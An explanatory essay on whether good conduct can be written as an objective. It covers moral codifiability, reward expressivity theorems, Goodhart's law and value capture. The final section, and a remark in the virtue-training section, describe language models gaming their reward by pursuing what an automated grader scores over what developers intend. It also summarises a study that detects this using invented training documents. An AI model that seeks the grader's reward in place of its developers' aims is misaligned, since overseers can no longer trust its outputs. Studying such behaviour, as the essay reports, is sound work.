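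Impartial kindness had a more mixed reception. In the first of four studies in *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018), 192 people read about a woman who either helped a member of her family or did more good for strangers. For example, she could spend a weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses after a flood. On a seven-point scale, people thought the woman who helped her family would make a better friend (6.1 against 5.1) and a better spouse (6.1 against 4.9), but a worse president (4.5 against 5.1). They rated the two women as equally moral, at 5.9. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), a study of nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries, similarly found that leaders gained trust by endorsing impartial concern for everyone's welfare and lost it by endorsing the sacrifice of some people to save others.

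So people don't seem to have a single picture of good character that either includes or excludes maximising, since they want a spouse to be partial and a president to be impartial. They may also be wrong about whom to trust. In a follow-up experiment, people who refused to drop the stranger through the trapdoor were seen as more trustworthy than those who would have done it, but were in fact no more trustworthy (*People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are*).

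Where people distrust maximisers, a consequentialist can count the lost trust as a bad consequence and advise people not to be maximisers. But it would be easier to fake devotion than to have it, and someone who faked it to win trust would deserve that trust less than someone who admitted to calculating.

### Trying to make the perfect choice

The journalist Sigal Samuel describes living by the guidance claim in Vox's *You can't optimize your way to being a good person* (2025). According to the essay's subtitle, trying to make the perfect moral choice every time "eroded my humanity".

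One such account is enough to show that trying to optimise can harm a conscientious person. It can't show how often this happens, because people who tried optimising and were fine have less reason to write about it. It also can't separate the effects of maximising from those of perfectionism. Catholic priests have long dealt with scrupulous penitents, who torment themselves over whether they have broken a rule but aren't maximising anything. To tell the two apart, we would have to compare people who try to do the most good with people who try equally hard never to do wrong.

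Railton could accept everything Samuel reports. If optimising makes someone miserable and less useful to others, a sophisticated consequentialist would stop. But a person who says that optimising eroded their humanity probably means that they became a worse person, not only that they felt bad or got less done. They could believe this even if their choices had done more good. To decide whether they are right, we need an idea of a good person that doesn't come from the objective they were trying to maximise.

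## Can what a good person knows be written down in advance?

On a view that goes back to Aristotle, a good person is someone who can tell how they should act in a given situation. We can explain this idea without mentioning an objective. But perhaps someone could write down what good people know, so that even a person with no moral judgement could act well by following the instructions. Philosophers call a moral outlook *codifiable* if we can state it as principles that such a person could apply correctly.

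### The knowledge of a kind person

The philosopher John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued that a good person's outlook is not codifiable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and needs no further reason to act kindly.
2. Sparing someone's feelings is sometimes wrong, for instance when it would violate another person's rights. So a kind person must also notice what fairness requires, and the same goes for every other virtue. The virtues therefore belong to a single ability to see what situations require.
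3. If this ability consisted in knowing a set of principles, a good person would accept whatever followed from applying those principles mechanically.
4. However carefully we draw up the principles, cases will turn up in which the mechanical verdict strikes a good person as wrong, and not because they have changed their mind.
5. So the ability does not consist in knowing a set of principles.

Premise 4 fits most people's experience of writing rules. A hospital might tell its staff to be honest with patients about their illnesses, then add an exception for patients who have asked not to know. If one of those patients has an infection that could kill his wife, the exception needs its own exception. Aristotle held that moral generalisations can be true only "for the most part", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes him as a forefather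 of this way of thinking. But McDowell doesn't prove premise 4. He says it should seem obvious to anyone not prejudiced against it.

McDowell thinks it is a prejudice to assume that people can't be consistent unless they are following a rule that someone could state. He argues against it with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. The pupil insists that this is going on in the same way. The teacher's examples were all below 1000, so they fit both ways of continuing. We are confident that real pupils won't do this. McDowell thinks our confidence rests on people's shared sense of what is similar to what, since we haven't seen a rule working inside their heads. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, we can't object to moral judgement for depending on it too.

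This is a good answer to someone who thinks moral judgement without rules must be arbitrary, but it doesn't support premise 4. "Add 2" depends on a shared sense of similarity, yet it is still a rule we can state and a pocket calculator can apply. McDowell accepts that we can explain each step in the series by citing the rule. So the Wittgenstein example shows that ethics *could* be a rational practice without a code, but it doesn't settle whether ethics has a code.

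McDowell also denies that a good person always weighs reasons against each other. He thinks that when courage requires someone to go into a burning house, the danger is "silenced", so a brave person treats it as no reason at all to stay out, rather than as a reason that is outweighed. An objective function that adds up pros and cons would still subtract something for the danger. We could set that weight to zero whenever courage requires going in, but then we would have to know when courage requires it before we could do the sum.

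### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of *moral particularism*, has another argument against fixed weights. He holds that a feature that counts against an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count in favour. Tsu's *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness* illustrates this with lying. The fact that a statement is a lie is normally a reason not to make it, but in a bluffing game it can be a reason to make it. Dancy calls the fact that people are playing such a game an *enabler*, because it allows the lie to count in favour of making the statement but isn't itself a reason to lie.

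A function that subtracts 5 for every lie gives the wrong score to lies in bluffing games, but we can fix this by making it add 1 for those lies instead. So if Dancy is right, we can't give each feature one weight and add up the weights, but we might still be able to write down a more complicated function. To rule that out, a particularist has to show that however many exceptions we add, the function will still get some cases wrong.

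Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, argues that no finite set of principles could cover every combination of non-moral facts, because there are infinitely many combinations and any new fact might change how the others count. But a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases if they have something in common, as the steps in "add 2" do. Furlan would have to show that right acts have nothing in common, which is the point in dispute.

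Particularists need not deny that moral principles exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of their view may be that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. Principles would then be at best crutches, which a morally sensitive person would not need and which might even lead them astray. Someone could accept this objection to the guidance claim and still believe that a complete list of principles could be written.

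### Principles that hold other things being equal

W. D. Ross thought there were a few basic moral duties, none of them absolute: to keep our promises, make amends for our wrongs, repay what others have done for us, be just, help people, improve ourselves and avoid doing harm. These prima facie duties have exceptions only when two of them conflict, and even then the overridden duty keeps some moral weight.

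Ross's defenders can explain away many of Dancy's examples. Perhaps ordinary lies are wrong because they deceive people who haven't agreed to be deceived. Poker players have agreed, so a bluff lacks the feature that makes lying wrong, and that feature always counts against an act that has it.

The harder problem is what to do when the duties conflict. Ross's list shows that Malory has a duty to Chris and a duty to Sam, but not which matters more. The philosopher David McNaughton thinks that the duties can't be ranked in advance and that we have to judge case by case. He finds signs that Ross put avoiding harm above helping people, but nobody thinks it wrong to bruise a child's arm while pulling her out of the way of a bus. If McNaughton is right, a person without moral judgement could recite Ross's principles but not apply them.

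Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook made principles of this kind popular in medical ethics, try to avoid conflicts by making each principle more specific. Furlan compares the result to the 70,000-page American tax code, and points out that every conflict between two specific rules calls for another rule. Such a code would be too long to use as a guide, but the specification claim doesn't require the function to be short, though a code that never ended would be an objection to it.

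Tsu goes further in *Can Morality Be Codified*, examining four types of principle-based theory and arguing that none of them codifies morality. Tsu asks whether any true and coherent set of principles covers the moral facts, not whether people could discover or remember one. This distinction matters because Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has objected that arguments for uncodifiability show only that people are bad at formulating principles.

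Another option is to write the code in moral language. *A Particularist but Codifiable Virtue Ethics* proposes rules that refer to the virtues, and allows that even the reasons these rules express can count for an act in one case and against it in another. "Do what is honest" would be such a rule. We can write it down before the cases arise, but only someone who already knows what honesty requires can follow it.

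### Is there a pattern to learn?

A more ambitious reply comes from Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with someone who breaks a promise. We think this was wrong. Then we learn that it was the only way to save a life, and decide it was right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and go back to thinking it was wrong. Each time, a plain non-moral fact changes our moral judgement. Their argument against particularism is roughly this:

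1. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new ones.
2. If right acts had nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms, the examples would give a learner nothing to go on.
3. So right acts do have something in common that we could describe in non-moral terms, however complicated the description.

Some particularists hold that moral concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the acts they apply to have nothing in common that can be described in non-moral terms. Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that this conflicts with the platitude that a word applies to something because of what that thing is like. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against this objection.

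McDowell had already suggested how to resist premise 2. On his account, pupils bring their human nature and upbringing to the examples, so a little instruction is enough to sharpen their sense of which situations are alike. He thought it would be even more remarkable if they were guessing a hidden formula that no teacher had ever stated. Humour seems to work this way. Children learn what is funny without a definition, and jokes may have nothing in common except that they amuse creatures like us.

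But that is still something in common. If human beings respond to situations because of what the situations are like, then we could in principle describe which situations produce which responses without using any moral words. The description would have to be partly about people's brains, so it would look nothing like a moral principle. It would also have to include people's mistakes, such as the belief, held by most people in some societies, that slavery was right. So premise 1 seems to support, at most, a pattern in what people *judge* to be right.

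Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that evaluative terms appear shapeless for general reasons that aren't specific to evaluation. If so, we have a reason not to draw large conclusions from our failure to find the pattern. The difficulty of defining "kind" may tell us little about ethics, since "furniture" is hard to define too.

### A function nobody can state

We might avoid the search for a definition by letting a machine learn from examples, as children do. Engineers could collect a million descriptions of situations, ask people with good judgement for their verdicts, and train a program until it agrees with them. Even if the program then agreed with the same people about thousands of new situations, it would consist of billions of numbers, and nobody could say what principle they encode.

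In one way this would escape McDowell's argument. The program is finite, it existed before the new cases arose, and a patient clerk with no moral judgement could do the arithmetic. It would show that some *computable* function matches good people's verdicts, at least for situations like those tested. That is a much more interesting result than the existence of the trivial function of ones and zeros, which perhaps nobody can compute. McDowell could accept it, because he objected to explaining consistent judgement by a hidden rule in the mind, and the program is more like a mechanism than a rule. He allowed that a physical mechanism might be a good basis for predicting what someone will do.

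Fitting a function to a million examples of people's moral verdicts would not establish the full specification claim, because the process relies on moral judgement. The engineers have to choose whose verdicts to collect, and those people have to reach them. More judgement would be needed later, because two programs can agree on all million examples and disagree about the next case, just as Wittgenstein's pupil continues a series like everyone else up to 1000 and then differently. When the program disagrees with a wise person about a new kind of case, we can't work out from the million examples whether the program is wrong or is right about something the person missed.

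The program would not support the explanation claim either. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, the computer scientists Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) complain that a machine trained on human feedback has no real justification for its decisions beyond having maximised a number. If a friend serves a vegan lunch and says it seemed the right thing to do, we may accept that, but we would expect a fuller explanation from a machine. Engineers could train the program to give reasons as well as verdicts, but we would still need to find out whether the reasons had any effect on the verdicts.

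### Ethics as a reward

Engineers also try to build ethics into machines by writing a reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a machine tries different acts and receives a number, the reward, after each one. It gradually learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an act in each state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. The reward hypothesis, which Goodman attacked for ignoring hard choices, is the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising expected total reward.

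If the goal is to follow one particular policy, the hypothesis is trivially true. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, we can give a reward of +1 whenever the machine does what the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it doesn't, much like the ones and zeros earlier. The hypothesis is more interesting when the goal is a rule that several policies satisfy.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some rules of this kind can't be written as a reward if the reward depends only on the present state and act. We can see why from a simple rule about fairness. Ana and Ben have equally good grounds for an extension on an essay, and a machine decides Ana's request first and then Ben's. The rule is to grant both or neither. Let the reward be *a* for granting Ana's request and *a*′ for refusing it, and *b* and *b*′ for granting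 and refusing Ben's. Then:

1. Granting both earns *a* + *b*, and refusing both earns *a*′ + *b*′. The rule makes these policies equally good and better than any others, so each must earn the highest possible total. Call it *M*.
2. Granting only Ana's request earns *a* + *b*′, and granting only Ben's earns *a*′ + *b*. Together these two policies earn *a* + *a*′ + *b* + *b*′, which is 2*M*.
3. Neither can earn more than *M*, so each earns exactly *M*.
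4. So the two unfair policies are also among the best.

The two fair policies together always earn the same total as the two unfair ones, so the fair policies can't both earn more than the unfair ones, even if the fair policies are allowed to earn different amounts from each other.

We could give up on one of the fair policies and reward the machine with 1 unit for each extension it grants. It would then treat Ana and Ben alike, but only by luck. If the machine also lost 3 units because Ben's extension made extra work for the lecturer, it would grant Ana's request and refuse Ben's.

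*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition for a set of policies to be the optimal ones under some reward of this type. There must be a list of acceptable acts for each state, such that the set contains all the policies that always pick from these lists and no others. Any mixture of two optimal policies is then optimal too. The condition also means that no such reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. Nor can such a reward make a coin toss the only optimal way to choose between the doctor's two patients, unless we count the toss as a separate act with its own reward.

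### Remembering Ana

The students' case can be solved by making what happened to Ana part of the state. The machine gets no reward for its decision about Ana. It then gets 1 if it treats Ben the same way and 0 if it doesn't, so both fair policies now earn 1 and both unfair ones earn 0. Consequentialisers do something similar when they count facts about the past as part of an outcome.

A reward that can depend on any detail of the past may take a lot of memory and be hard to learn. With thirty students, there are more than 500 million possible histories by the time the machine reaches the last one, and each might need separate numbers. Abel and his colleagues doubt that such rewards are reasonable to learn. The fairness rule itself needs much less, since the machine only has to store what the first student got. But someone has to make the moral judgement that this is the fact about the past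 that matters, and build it into the machine.

Abel and his colleagues picked sets of acceptable policies at random in small artificial environments, most with four states and three possible acts, and checked whether any reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed, and the proportion rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or showing that there is none.

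Another of their theorems shows that a rule may be expressible as a reward in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the machine will work in may therefore be unable to choose the right reward in advance, even if they know exactly what the rule is.

### What a goal must be like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, and of gambles over histories. If the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some reward fits it, because we can set the reward for each event equal to the utility it adds to the history so far. But to calculate that amount, the machine may have to remember the whole history, which may be impossible.

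For a reward that depends only on the latest event, they add a fifth axiom. Suppose *A* and *B* are two ways for things to go on, and *t* is an event that might come first. If *u* is the utility of a history, the axiom requires that

*u*(*t*, then *A*) − *u*(*t*, then *B*) = *γ*(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)]

where *γ*(*t*) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on *t*. An earlier event can shrink the difference between *A* and *B*, or remove it, but can't reverse it. (Bowling and his colleagues state the axiom in terms of gambles, so that it doesn't presuppose the utilities.) A ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if some reward of this type, with later rewards discounted by *γ*, represents it.

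The fairness rule violates the fifth axiom. Let *A* be granting Ben's request and *B* refusing it. If Ana has received an extension, *A* is better, so *u*(*A*) must be higher than *u*(*B*). If Ana hasn't, *B* is better, so *u*(*B*) must be higher than *u*(*A*).

Much of ordinary morality depends on what has already happened, including Ross's duties to keep promises, make amends and repay others. Giving a neighbour £50 may be right if I borrowed it last week and foolish if I didn't. A designer who wants a machine to respect these duties must make sure the state records every debt, promise and injury that might matter, and so has to know what might matter.

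Some moral rules violate the older axioms instead. Consider an absolutist who wants to do as much good as possible while keeping the risk of killing someone below 5%. Option *A* does 1 unit of good at no risk, and option *B* does 10 units with an 8% risk, so the absolutist prefers *A*. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether they get their chosen option or do nothing. Choosing *B* then carries a 4% risk, which is allowed, and does 5 units of good on average, compared with half a unit for *A*. The absolutist therefore switches to *B*, which violates independence. Bowling and his colleagues show that goals with this kind of limit can also violate continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that anyone who writes a goal as a reward also assumes completeness, which means that any two options can be compared.

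These theorems show that a reward can express a great deal if the state is rich enough and the moral view ranks gambles in the way the theorems assume, so they don't refute the specification claim. They also help a designer find out which assumption has failed, but they don't supply the ranking.

### When is a reward a moral one?

Knoks and Slavkovik propose a test for when a reward-maximising machine behaves morally. The machine needs a separate reward function that represents morality, just as another might represent its own interests, and a policy is morally right if it maximises this moral reward. They apply the test to three earlier projects.

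In a 2016 paper, Abel and two colleagues described a machine that doesn't know whether it ought to bake a cake for three people or kill them. Baking is worth 1 if baking is right, killing is worth 3 if killing is right, and the machine can first ask a companion which act is right. If the wrong act is worth 0, the two possibilities are equally likely and asking carries no penalty, the expected value is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once and 2 for asking first. So the machine asks, which seems sensible. Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the separate ethical function but find the moral theory in the example very odd, since it makes killing three people the best act in one of the two possibilities.

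Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues trained a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. They inferred a second reward from demonstrations by players who avoided eating ghosts. This reward strongly penalised eating a ghost, but it also favoured ordinary success in the game. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the inferred reward represents neither morality nor self-interest, so there is no principled basis for calling the program's behaviour moral.

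Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the machine a separate reward for each value and rank the values lexically, so that a higher value always takes priority over a lower one. Knoks and Slavkovik like the separate rewards, because an act can have several reasons for and against it, and a single number hides them. If Malory's helping Sam scores +2, the score doesn't show that Malory broke a promise and ought to apologise. But they object to the fixed ranking, because a promise can matter more than someone's welfare in some situations and less in others. Saving a drowning child, for example, matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner. McDowell had already said of people that nobody can rank a good person's concerns in advance of all the predicaments life may bring.

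Knoks and Slavkovik's test helps us notice when engineers have mixed morality with something else, but it assumes that the moral reward is right. By this test, the machine that kills three people after its companion says that killing is right has behaved morally, though most of us would say its reward function was wrong.

### Training a virtue

Some researchers want to give machines stable traits instead of a moral score to maximise. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that written rules fail in unfamiliar situations, and that a single reward hides conflicts between values and encourages the machine to game it. They suggest that machines should learn from imperfect examples of good behaviour, much as McDowell's pupils do. They would test whether a trait such as honesty persists when the incentives or the machine's partners change.

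One method they discuss starts with a template of virtuous behaviour, such as acting honestly 90% of the time. The machine maximises its ordinary reward minus a penalty for departing from the template. The penalty is the average squared difference between the machine's probabilities and the template's, multiplied by a weight *λ*. Other researchers have tried this in a simple role-playing game and found that a higher *λ* made the program behave more like the template.

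A small calculation shows what kind of honesty this is. Suppose the machine can act honestly, or lie and gain *g* units of reward. If it acts honestly with probability *p*, it maximises

*g*(1 − *p*) − *λ*(*p* − 0.9)²

which is highest when *p* = 0.9 − *g*/(2*λ*), or at zero if that is negative. With *λ* = 5, a machine that can gain 1 unit by lying is honest 80% of the time. If it goes on learning after the gain rises to 5, it becomes honest 40% of the time, and at 9 it always lies. A larger *λ* raises the price of its honesty without making it priceless. An honest person might also give way to a large enough bribe, but we would call that a failure of honesty, whereas the machine would be doing exactly what its objective requires.

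Ghasemi and Crowley also propose a system that first blocks forbidden acts and then chooses between a virtuous policy and a utilitarian one, according to context. Most of the moral difficulty would then lie in knowing which policy suits which context. They hope the machine could learn this by interacting with others.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat virtue ethics, like its rivals, as a strategy for agents with limited time and computing power. They assume every course of action has a true moral value, which is the sum over time of scores for individuals and pairs of individuals. A strategy is better the closer it comes to the choices of an agent who could calculate this value exactly. This may help explain why people with limited time rely on honesty and kindness instead of calculating what to do. But Kanwal and colleagues don't argue for any particular values,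 so they leave the scores unspecified.

Ghasemi and Crowley end by asking whether machines can learn virtues without reducing all ethical guidance to a single number, and suspect that standard reinforcement learning may not allow it. The template method does make this reduction. It subtracts dishonesty from profit, so it has to set how much profit offsets a given amount of dishonesty.

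## What happens when a stated measure of good conduct becomes the goal?

Nobody has written down a complete objective for good conduct, but people often write down partial ones. Schools count exam passes, charities count meals served, and someone who wants to be kinder might count good deeds. Each count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is valuable, and it can be quite accurate until somebody tries to raise it.

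The economist Charles Goodhart made the best-known remark about this at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had set targets for the money supply, relying on its steady relationship with the rest of the economy. Such relationships then broke down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities the banks had targeted. Goodhart said that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people trying to use it for control. In his own account, reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), he calls this a humorous throwaway line. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may be real but depends heavily on the institutions of the time. Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording.

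In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) warned that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work they are using it to monitor. One of his examples was the American army's use of body counts to measure progress in Vietnam, which gave soldiers a new goal of having bodies to count.

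Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that pushing a metric too far can fail in several ways. People may neglect what the metric leaves out, select for its errors, or deliberately game it. Any of these can happen without the others.

### Ten hours a week

Rosa has ten hours a week for other people. She spends *d* hours on good deeds that an app can count, such as shifts at a food bank, and *k* hours on kindness that it can't, such as listening to a friend whose mother is dying. Suppose the true value of her week is √*d* + √*k*, so that each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before.

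| Hours of counted deeds | Hours of uncounted kindness | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Rosa starts with two hours of counted deeds and decides to raise her score. For the first three hours she moves, the true value rises with the score, so if she checked then, she would conclude that the app was working. After that, the score keeps rising but the true value falls, even though the app hasn't made any mistakes and Rosa hasn't cheated. Moving the last hour does the most damage because it takes away the only hour of kindness she had left, and the true value ends up well below where it started.

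Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- More of any feature is always better for the person.
- Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to give up some of one feature to get more of another.
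- The robot pushes its objective as high as it can.

If the world settles into a final state, every feature that the objective leaves out will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still reduce that feature a little to increase one that the objective includes, so the state wouldn't be final.

This need not be a disaster. If the true value of Rosa's week were simply *d* + *k*, it would be 10 however she divided her time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when the person is certain to end up worse off, however the robot goes about its task, and they give two requirements. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure under some technical conditions. Second, at least one feature the robot's objective leaves out must be able to fall far enough. Rosa's kindness can't fall below zero,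 so the true value can't drop below 3.16. If she could raise her score by mistreating people, and there were no limit to how badly she could treat them, the loss might have no limit either.

They illustrate the result with a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, post diversity and community well-being. The total value of all four eventually falls below its starting point, whichever two the website maximises.

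One remedy is to hold the unmentioned features fixed, so that any gain on the proxy is a gain overall. This would protect Rosa's eight hours of kindness but leave her no time for extra shifts. Another is to keep revising the objective to favour whatever matters most at the margin. If the robot isn't wasteful and doesn't change the world faster than people can react, this guarantees an improvement until the features matter equally. Rosa would count deeds until she reached five hours and then stop. But she would have to notice when an hour with her friend had become worth as much as an hour at the food bank, because the app can't show it.

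### Honouring the clerk's mistakes

A charity with 1,000 volunteers wants to honour the most generous. The hours its volunteers actually worked last year range evenly from 0 to 100. The records are accurate, except that a clerk accidentally added 500 hours to the totals of ten random volunteers.

If the charity honours the 100 people with the highest recorded hours, it gets the ten whose hours were recorded wrongly and the 90 most generous of the other volunteers. On average, these 100 people really worked about 91 hours. If it honours only the top ten, all of them are there by mistake. They probably worked about 50 hours each, so the charity would have done as well choosing at random. Nobody neglected anything or cheated here either. The selection failed because the highest scores had the biggest errors.

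El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this effect by treating a measure as the sum of the true goal and an error. They ask how well the measure tracks the goal among the options with the highest scores, usually assuming that the error is unrelated to the goal. The answer depends on how common very large errors are:

- If errors follow the familiar bell curve, the correlation among the top options shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly.
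- If large errors are more common, the correlation can disappear. Selecting more strictly is then useless, which they call *weak* Goodhart.
- If huge errors are more common than hugely good options, the correlation can become negative. Selecting more strictly then does harm, which they call *strong* Goodhart.

Their results suggest that, when large errors are common, a measure with an overall correlation of 0.9 with the goal may be unsafe for selecting any group smaller than the top 49% of options. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

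Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal. They add a *benign* case, in which the correlation between the score and the goal vanishes among the top options but the goal keeps rising. For example, suppose the goal and the error are independent, both follow bell curves, and the goal has three times the error's variance. Then on average, about three quarters of a very high score reflects real merit, however high the score is. They also describe a case in which selecting the highest scores drives the goal to its minimum, because the worst options tend to have the largest errors, as if the laziest volunteers had the most inflated records.

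So Strathern's version of the law is too strong. A measure can remain useful as a target, depending on its errors. But to know what the errors are like, we would have to compare the measure with the true goal, and people usually adopt a measure because they can't observe the goal directly.

### Correct answers in Atlanta

Once a score affects people's jobs, they have a reason to falsify it. The public school system in Atlanta, Georgia, set each school yearly targets for test results, and principals who missed them risked dismissal. In 2011, state investigators reported cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they had examined. They named 178 teachers and principals, of whom 82 had confessed. Some had rubbed out pupils' wrong answers and filled in the right ones.

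Before so much depended on the scores, they may well have been a fair guide to what children knew. Afterwards, they were least reliable in the schools where staff had changed the most answers, and a child who needed extra help could appear not to need it. The case shows that a measure can fail even if it leaves out nothing important and its errors used to be small. It doesn't show that every target leads to fraud, since most teachers with targets don't falsify tests.

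The teachers who changed answers also knew that they were cheating. They still understood that raising a child's score was different from teaching the child well, even if they had stopped acting on it.

### Value capture

Sometimes people lose sight of the difference between a measure and what they value. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture*. It happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their thinking. A person might buy a fitness tracker to be healthier and then come to care mainly about their daily steps, even when their knees hurt.

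In his 2026 book *The Score*, Nguyen asks why scoring systems are so enjoyable in games and so draining at work. Players take up a game's simple goal for an evening and then drop it, but a school ranking or a performance target applies to the rest of life and is much harder to escape. He also argues that such measures leave so much out because large organisations need numbers that people in different places can collect and compare without knowing the details of each case. To get those numbers, organisations have to strip out whatever depends on the details, which may be what mattered most to the person being measured.

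Suppose Rosa has reached ten hours of counted deeds. If she still cares about her friend, she will notice that they haven't spoken for weeks, and she may cut back on her shifts. But if the app has captured her values, she will see only a perfect score. Revising the objective as one goes along therefore works as a remedy only if somebody still cares about what the objective leaves out.

People's values change all the time, and a simple number can help them. Someone who has given up drinking may do well to count the days. But they count the days for the sake of their health or their family, and they would probably stop if the counting made things worse. A captured Rosa no longer has a further purpose like this. The harder problem is that she might sincerely approve of her new values, like the law graduate who gets used to tricking tenants. To say that she has lost something, we have to judge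 her by a standard other than the one she now accepts.

### Doing the most good

Perhaps Rosa's mistake was to aim at something so narrow, and she should have aimed directly at doing as much good as possible. Effective altruists, who use evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good, come closest to trying this. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used to think that their core idea was beyond dispute. Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, explains why he changed his mind. His argument is roughly this:

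1. To maximise something is to put everything else aside for its sake.
2. This is a terrible idea unless you are really sure that you have chosen the right thing.
3. Nobody can define or reliably measure "the most good", and effective altruists disagree deeply about it. Some think that the more people there are in the long-run future, the better, while others think something close to the opposite.
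4. So people who try to do the most good, without limits or reservations, are asking for trouble.

Sigal Samuel's essay described what optimising did to one person, but Karnofsky was mostly worried about a community. He expected its members to split into hostile camps, to deceive people when that seemed to help the cause, and to let down friends who needed them at an inconvenient time. He thought effective altruists mostly avoided all this because they were reasonable people with a normal mixture of values, and that their ideas alone would not have protected them.

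Two months later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the biggest donors to effective altruist causes, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. After the collapse, Karnofsky wrote that he had become more concerned. He said he would keep most of the essay but make the part about avoiding the dangers less reassuring. He also now thought a small number of bad actors could do more harm than he had realised.

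A single case isn't enough evidence that trying to do the most good leads to fraud, since plenty of people commit fraud without any moral theory. Moderation also has drawbacks. If the best charities do ten times as much good per pound as decent ones, a donor who settles for a decent one gives up most of the good they could have done. One reader of Karnofsky's essay replied that effective altruists already face strong pressure towards moderation, because they want to be liked and to live normal lives.

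The main reply to Karnofsky is that he has criticised only bad maximising. If deception destroys trust and makes a movement less effective, a better objective would count that harm, and anyone who maximised it correctly would be honest. Karnofsky anticipates this, and his first answer is that honesty is partly good in itself, as well as useful. This won't do much to persuade his critics, since they can add honesty to the objective too.

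His second, better point is that even if an objective is correct, encouraging people to maximise it can make things worse by its own standard. Suppose 100 people set out to do the most good. Eighty conclude that this requires honesty, and each does 10 units of good. The other twenty conclude that it requires deception, and each does 50 units of harm. Together they leave the world 200 units worse off, although the objective included all the harm and most of them applied it correctly.

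A consequentialist can accept this and keep quiet about the objective. Sidgwick thought a utilitarian might reasonably hope that most people would reject utilitarianism, and Williams mocked this as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. The position is consistent, but it relies on the few people who know the true objective to avoid the mistakes everyone else would make with it, and FTX is a reason to doubt that we can tell who those people are.

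### Pleasing the grader

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the objective engineers write for a machine is at best a proxy for what they want, and that the system they train may not satisfy even that objective. So even a reward that expresses a goal perfectly might produce a system that pursues something else.

When engineers train a language model by reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* typically scores its answers, and the scores serve as the reward. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

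Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. They take two copies of the same model.
2. They train the first copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers in which the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones.
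3. They train the second copy on similar documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses single quotation marks.

If the first copy uses single quotation marks more often, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'. Both styles work equally well in code, so code quality is no reason to prefer one. The documents have to include both preferences, because a model that had learned only the grader's might treat it as the users' preference too.

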